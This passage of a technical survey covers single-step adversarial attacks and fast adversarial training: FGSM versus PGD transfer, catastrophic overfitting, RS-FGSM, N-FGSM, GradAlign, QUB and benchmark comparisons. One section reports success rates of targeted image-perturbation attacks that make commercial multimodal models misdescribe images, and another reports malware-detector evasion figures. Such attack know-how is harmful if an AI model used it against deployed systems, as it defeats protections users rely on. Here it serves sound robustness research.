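The success rates include the 11.8% of files that the forest misclassified before the attack. These files don't change the gap between the attacks, but they account for most of the success at the smallest budget, where FGSM scored 18.9% and PGD 16.0%.

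Alevcan and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, which their figures don't show. They define a transferability score as success on the forest divided by success on the surrogate. Dividing success on the forest by the published scores gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. If PGD had fitted the surrogate more closely, it should have succeeded there more often. The constant rate also conflicts with their statement that success on the surrogate rises with ε, so the scores may contain an error.

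The statistical test is not strong evidence either, because it treats the eight budgets as separate samples although they all involve the same files and the same two models. With 1,195 test files, a gap of 7.7 points is larger than sampling error alone would normally produce, but the experiment can't show whether FGSM would still lead with another surrogate or target.

It is also unclear whether a working program could have the altered measurements, because Alevcan and colleagues changed the numbers without turning them back into files. Some measurements are whole-number counts or yes/no flags, which can't change by a small fraction of a standard deviation. Others depend on one another, so a real change to a file would alter several at once. The success rate for working programs could therefore be much lower than the rate measured on the altered numbers.

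### Targeted attacks on multimodal models

Single-step attacks do much worse when they must make the target give one particular wrong answer. Dong and colleagues tested this with six surrogates and a maximum perturbation of 48/255. On ordinary networks that were not among the surrogates, FGSM produced the chosen class for at most 0.5% of images. Twenty plain steps produced it for 3% to 9%, and twenty steps with momentum for 11% to 18%.

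Current transfer attacks on large multimodal models, which take both images and text as input, are often targeted and use hundreds of steps. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tried to make models describe one image as if it were another. An attack counted as successful if a judge model rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. The figures are averages for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 100 pairs of images.

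| Steps, with ε = 16/255 | Success | ε, with 300 steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.0% | 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 48.7% | 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 300 | 60.0% | 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 500 | 62.3% | 32/255 | 80.0% |

Halving the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 reduced success about as much as cutting the steps from 300 to 50. Increasing the steps from 300 to 500 produced seven more successes in 300 attempts, a gain that could be due to chance. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), average success on six commercial models was highest at 300 steps and slightly lower at 400 and 500.

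Neither sweep includes a single-step attack, but both show that extra steps can keep improving transfer well beyond the ten or twenty used in the early ImageNet tests.

### Equal budget, equal size or equal cost

FGSM transfers better than an iterative attack mainly when the attacks are untargeted, have the same max-norm budget, and use one surrogate and no momentum. When the perturbations had equal $\ell_2$ size, FGSM's lead disappeared on ordinary ImageNet networks, but part of it remained on the malware detector.

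The ranking changes again when attacks are compared at the same number of gradient evaluations. With one evaluation, BIM and MI-FGSM are the same as FGSM if their step size is ε. With a few more, an attacker may do better to add surrogate networks than plain steps, since FGSM on three networks transferred more often than ten plain steps on one. Ten steps with momentum on a single network transferred more often still. FGSM needs less computation, but this is little help for targeted attacks because it almost never produced the chosen class.

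## Single-step attacks in adversarial training

An attacker who needs a single adversarial example can usually run a hundred gradient evaluations to find it. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, needs a new example for every image on each pass through the training set. The speed of single-step attacks therefore matters most here, but their weaknesses also matter more because the network can adapt to the attack.

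### The cost of each update

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find weights θ that keep this loss low. Training can't solve the inner problem exactly, so it attacks each batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked images.

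Ordinary training takes one gradient evaluation per batch. FGSM training takes two, one for the attack and one for the update, and training with *K*-step PGD takes *K* + 1. Seven-step PGD should therefore take about four times as long as FGSM. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report a ratio of 4.1, with one epoch, or pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, taking 25.4 seconds with FGSM and 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD. "Free" adversarial training took 13.1 seconds per epoch because it gets the input gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass.

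Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. To reach 45% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, FGSM training (with a modification described below) needed 15 epochs, PGD training 10 and free training 80. These runs took 6.3, 17.5 and 17.4 minutes respectively, so FGSM training was 2.8 times as fast as PGD training overall, compared with four times as fast per epoch.

Wong and colleagues also compare their 6 minutes of training with about 80 hours for an earlier PGD run. Most of that difference comes from changes unrelated to the attack. With a better learning-rate schedule, half-precision arithmetic and far fewer epochs, PGD training itself took 17.5 minutes, though on a different network from the 80-hour run.

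### Label leaking

In ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM examples more accurately (86% to 89%) than clean images (76.6%).

FGSM's perturbation depends on the correct label, and a network that sees enough of these perturbations can learn to predict the label from them. This is called label leaking. A label counts as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it.

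The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72% to 73% on attacked ones. They therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label. This seems too broad, since PGD also uses the true label and is still a standard test. The problem more likely arises when an attack uses the label to make a perturbation simple enough for the network to recognise.

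### Gradient masking

A network can also lower its training loss by making the attack fail. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that single-step training has two kinds of solution. In one, no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss. In the other, damaging perturbations exist, but the gradient at the original image doesn't lead to them. The training loss is low in both cases, so minimizing it doesn't favor the first.

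The network tested was an Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step attacks. The table gives its error rates over all images at a max-norm budget of 16/256. The attacks step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
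| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random move, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Adversarial training appeared to remove almost all of the damage when the network was tested with the one-step attack. But a perturbation computed on a different network, which should be weaker, caused more errors than one computed from the network's own gradient. Adding a random perturbation to the image before computing the gradient raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%.

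The gradients were larger on average in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one (0.17 compared with 0.10), so they had not vanished, but they pointed in less useful directions. The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

The random move differs from the two-step attack only in its first half-step, which takes a random direction instead of following the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from its higher error rate that the trained network's local gradients are worse than random directions. This holds for Inception v3, but on a second trained network, Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack had the higher error rate, 41.6% compared with 37.5%.

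Ensemble adversarial training trains a network partly on adversarial examples generated on other networks, whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training can't weaken those examples by distorting its own loss surface. For Inception v3, the method lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. It did not help against an attacker with access to the gradients, since error rates under the random-move and iterative attacks stayed about the same.

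### A random move before the gradient step

Tramèr and colleagues named the attack with a random first move R+FGSM. It splits the budget between a random move of size α and a gradient step of size ε − α:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(x',y)\big).$$

Here *z* is a list of random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. The version that Wong and colleagues use for training, RS-FGSM, has the same random start as PGD:

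$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_0,y))\big).$$

Both attacks have two steps but compute the gradient only once. Unlike regional enhancement, a random start treats every pixel alike and only changes the point at which the attack computes the gradient.

An example with a single input value shows why a random start helps. Suppose the margin is 0.5 at the original value and falls by 8 per unit as the value rises, except within 0.01 of the original, where it rises by 8 per unit. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM uses the slope at the original value, so it lowers the value by 0.1 and ends with a margin of 1.14. Raising the value by 0.1 would have given a margin of −0.14 and a wrong label. R+FGSM with α = 0.05 starts its gradient step outside the region where the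 slope is reversed, and succeeds whenever its random move is upwards, which happens half the time. RS-FGSM succeeds about 49% of the time with α = ε, 61% with α = 1.25ε and 90% with α = 2ε.

The strongest of these attacks is not the best one to train with. Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
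|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| RS-FGSM, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| RS-FGSM, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| RS-FGSM, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to cover the whole perturbation budget. RS-FGSM with α = 2ε changes every value by the full ε, as FGSM does, because a step of that size reaches the edge of the budget from any starting point. R+FGSM with α = ε/2 either leaves a value unchanged or changes it by the full ε. RS-FGSM with α = ε changes about half the values by the full ε and the rest by amounts spread evenly between 0 and ε.

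Results on MNIST are consistent with this. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM training gave over 90% accuracy on R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% under PGD. RS-FGSM training gave 88.8% under PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 89.9% for PGD training, though on a different network. At ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues used a solver to prove that no adversarial example existed for 96.8% of images after RS-FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking can't explain those figures, because the proof doesn't rely on an attack.

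The claim that RS-FGSM is as effective as PGD training is less convincing on CIFAR-10. With the same schedule and numerical precision, PGD training was 4.6 points more robust. It also took 5.7 times as long, which its extra gradient evaluations don't fully explain. The times per epoch imply that PGD training ran for about 39 epochs and RS-FGSM for about 29. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared RS-FGSM only with free training. At a perturbation size of 2/255, RS-FGSM reached about the same robust accuracy as free training (43.4% and 43.3%) in 12 hours instead of 52.

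### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well at first, but then accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero while accuracy on the training attack stays high. Wong and colleagues rescued some runs by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping training when it fell. For plain FGSM, this gave 38.9% robust accuracy instead of zero.

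*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) followed the collapse more closely by saving the weights every 25 to 100 batches. A ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. The main drop took about 75 batches, less than a fifth of an epoch. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero.

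Weak iterative attacks also failed to reveal the collapse. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, measured robust accuracy rose to 86%. By then the training attack had almost no effect, so the network was effectively training on clean images, which would explain the better clean accuracy.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly where the training attack landed, but not at points on the way there. The loss around each image had the same shape as in the earlier overshooting example, but here training had created that shape.

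Signs of the distortion appear before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training examples already have a lower loss after the attack than before it, and proposes a penalty to limit their number. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that a network learns as a trigger for a particular answer. On this account, the collapse resembles label leaking, because in both the perturbation itself helps the network give the right answer.

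Pan kept a running average of the weights during training and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD along the straight line from this average to the current weights. After the collapse, the loss varied by at most 7.5% along the line, while the accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to return the network to robust weights.

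This is a better explanation of why training doesn't recover than of why the collapse starts. Pan's argument treats the movement as random drift with no preferred direction, but he says this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the case he measured, where the average eventually drifts as well. Something must be pushing the weights towards the collapse, and the distorted loss around each image is a plausible cause.

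### Gradient alignment and larger noise

A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't remove its cause. It also makes the perturbation smaller. With α = ε, the spread of values described above gives an $\ell_2$ size about 18% below FGSM's. A smaller perturbation stays closer to the region where the gradient is accurate, but it still leaves that region once the budget is large enough.

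*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports collapses for both FGSM and RS-FGSM over a range of budgets. At a small budget of 2/255, where the linear approximation is more accurate, plain FGSM training worked well, with 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 WRN-28-10, compared with 71.5% for RS-FGSM. So the random start doesn't always help when there is no risk of collapse.

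The perturbation size at which training collapses also depends on the network's starting weights and on how many of them are trained. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), FGSM training of a ResNet-50 from scratch on the Caltech256 image dataset collapsed at ε = 8. Fine-tuning a pre-trained Swin transformer stayed stable for ε below 24 when only its bias terms were trained, and below 16 with small added modules. The architectures differ, so pre-training may not be the only reason for the difference in stability.

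GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, introduced, acts on the curvature directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradient changes direction within the budget:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradient points the same way throughout the budget, the penalty is zero and one step is about as informative as several. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so shrinking the gradient doesn't reduce it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the penalty prevented the collapse at larger budgets and narrowed the gap to ten-step PGD training. The drawback is extra computation, because the weight update has to differentiate through the gradients.

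Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified GradAlign in two stages in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*. They first aligned the logits instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then removed the alignment and kept only the noise added to the image, which also prevented the collapse.

N-FGSM, also from 2022, uses noise in a similar way. It draws the noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result to the budget afterwards:

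$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-k\varepsilon,k\varepsilon).$$

With *k* = 2 and α = ε, N-FGSM can change a value by up to 3ε, and its perturbations have an $\ell_2$ size about 1.5 times that of FGSM's. N-FGSM and RS-FGSM therefore train on perturbations of quite different sizes, even at the same nominal ε. Comparing the trained networks is still fair if both are tested against the same attack, but some of N-FGSM's advantage may come from training on larger changes.

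N-FGSM doesn't work well on every dataset. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on PathMNIST, a medical-image dataset, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With settings from earlier work, N-FGSM reached only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, while their own method, SORA, reached 35.54%. The two methods were much closer on ImageNet-100, where N-FGSM reached 15.52% and SORA 18.56%.

SORA adjusts the step size to the curvature. If *g* is the gradient before the step and *g′* the gradient after it, SORA keeps a running average *v* of $\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'/\|g\|_1$, which equals 1 if the gradient doesn't change. The largest allowed step for the next batch is

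$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big) \quad\text{for } v<1,$$

and 2ε otherwise. Each value then takes a random step between 0 and α*. At 8/255, the limit starts to shrink once *v* falls below about 0.68. Training already computes both gradients, so this takes almost no extra time. On CIFAR-10 the limit stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, while on PathMNIST it kept changing. Removing the adaptive limit reduced PathMNIST accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%.

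### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

Changing the loss is another way to improve single-step training. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the attack as it is and replace the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image with a larger quantity. Let *f*(*x*) be the logits for the original image and *d* = *f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*) the change that the attack causes. The quadratic upper bound (QUB) is

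$$L_{\text{QUB}} = L(f(x)) + d^{\mathsf T}\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac14\|d\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the first-order increase in the loss due to the change in logits, and the third penalises any large change in the logits. The bound holds because cross-entropy has limited curvature as a function of the logits.

Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 2 and 0, with the first class correct, and an attack changes them to 0.5 and 1. The clean loss is 0.13, the second term is 0.30 and the third is 0.81, for a total of 1.24. The actual loss on the attacked image is 0.97.

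QUB bounds the loss only at the perturbation the attack found, not at more damaging ones the attack missed, so it can't replace a good attack. You and Lee's results on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255 show how much the attack matters.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | With QUB | Hours | Hours with QUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 43.34% | 38.48% | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
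| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.33% | 49.91% | 2.34 | 2.64 |

N-FGSM with QUB came within 1.3 points of ordinary PGD training and took 30% as long. But QUB improved PGD training almost as much, so the gap between single-step and ten-step training hardly changed when both used it. GradAlign took longer than PGD and was less robust.

QUB made RS-FGSM worse, which You and Lee attribute to the poor quality of its training examples. A collapse may also have contributed. You and Lee kept the version of each network that did best under PGD on separate validation images, and for RS-FGSM with QUB that version had a clean accuracy of only 71.1%, down from 84.3%. When Wong and colleagues stopped training early to avoid a collapse, their networks had about the same clean accuracy (71%).

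### Single-step and PGD training under the same conditions

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares networks trained with more than twenty methods, using the same architecture, schedule and data for each. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and training time on CIFAR-10 as a share of the time for PGD with averaged weights. Two of the strongest single-step methods are NuAT, which penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images, and LIET, which removes label information during training.

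| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 28% |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 27% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 28% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 80% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 42% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 37% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 99% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 100% |

FGSM's score is above zero because Pan and Yao also kept the best version of each network, probably from before the collapse. RS-FGSM's results on CIFAR-10 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

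Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. The saving in time is more certain than any gain in robustness, which depends on which PGD result they use. They say that every method used weight averaging, but they list PGD with averaging separately, which implies that the plain PGD entry did not use it. Averaging added 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and took almost no extra time. Compared with PGD with averaging, the best single-step methods were 0.4 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 behind on CIFAR-100. A single-step method came out ahead only on Tiny ImageNet, where LIET reached 19.88% and PGD 19.77%.

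Pan's newer method uses a running average of the weights to undo a collapse. After each epoch, it measures accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD. If accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with the average. The training loss also penalises differences between clean and attacked logits, much as QUB and NuAT do, so each batch takes three forward passes.

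This method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny ImageNet. PGD with averaging reached 50.49%, 26.90% and 19.77%, respectively. A CIFAR-10 run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

There is little evidence that the reset helps. It was never needed on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, so the gains there come from the training loss. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the reset collapsed and none of four runs with it enabled did, but only one of those four used it. Pan acknowledges that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

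The threshold also has to be about right. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of ten triggered the reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. In another run, validation accuracy stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, which this check can't detect.

The 0.25-point lead over PGD on CIFAR-100 also calls for some caution. Pan tuned the strength of the logit penalties separately for each dataset and reports test accuracy for several settings, from 25.5% to 27.15%. If he used those test results to choose the setting, that choice alone could explain the lead, which amounts to 25 images in 10,000.
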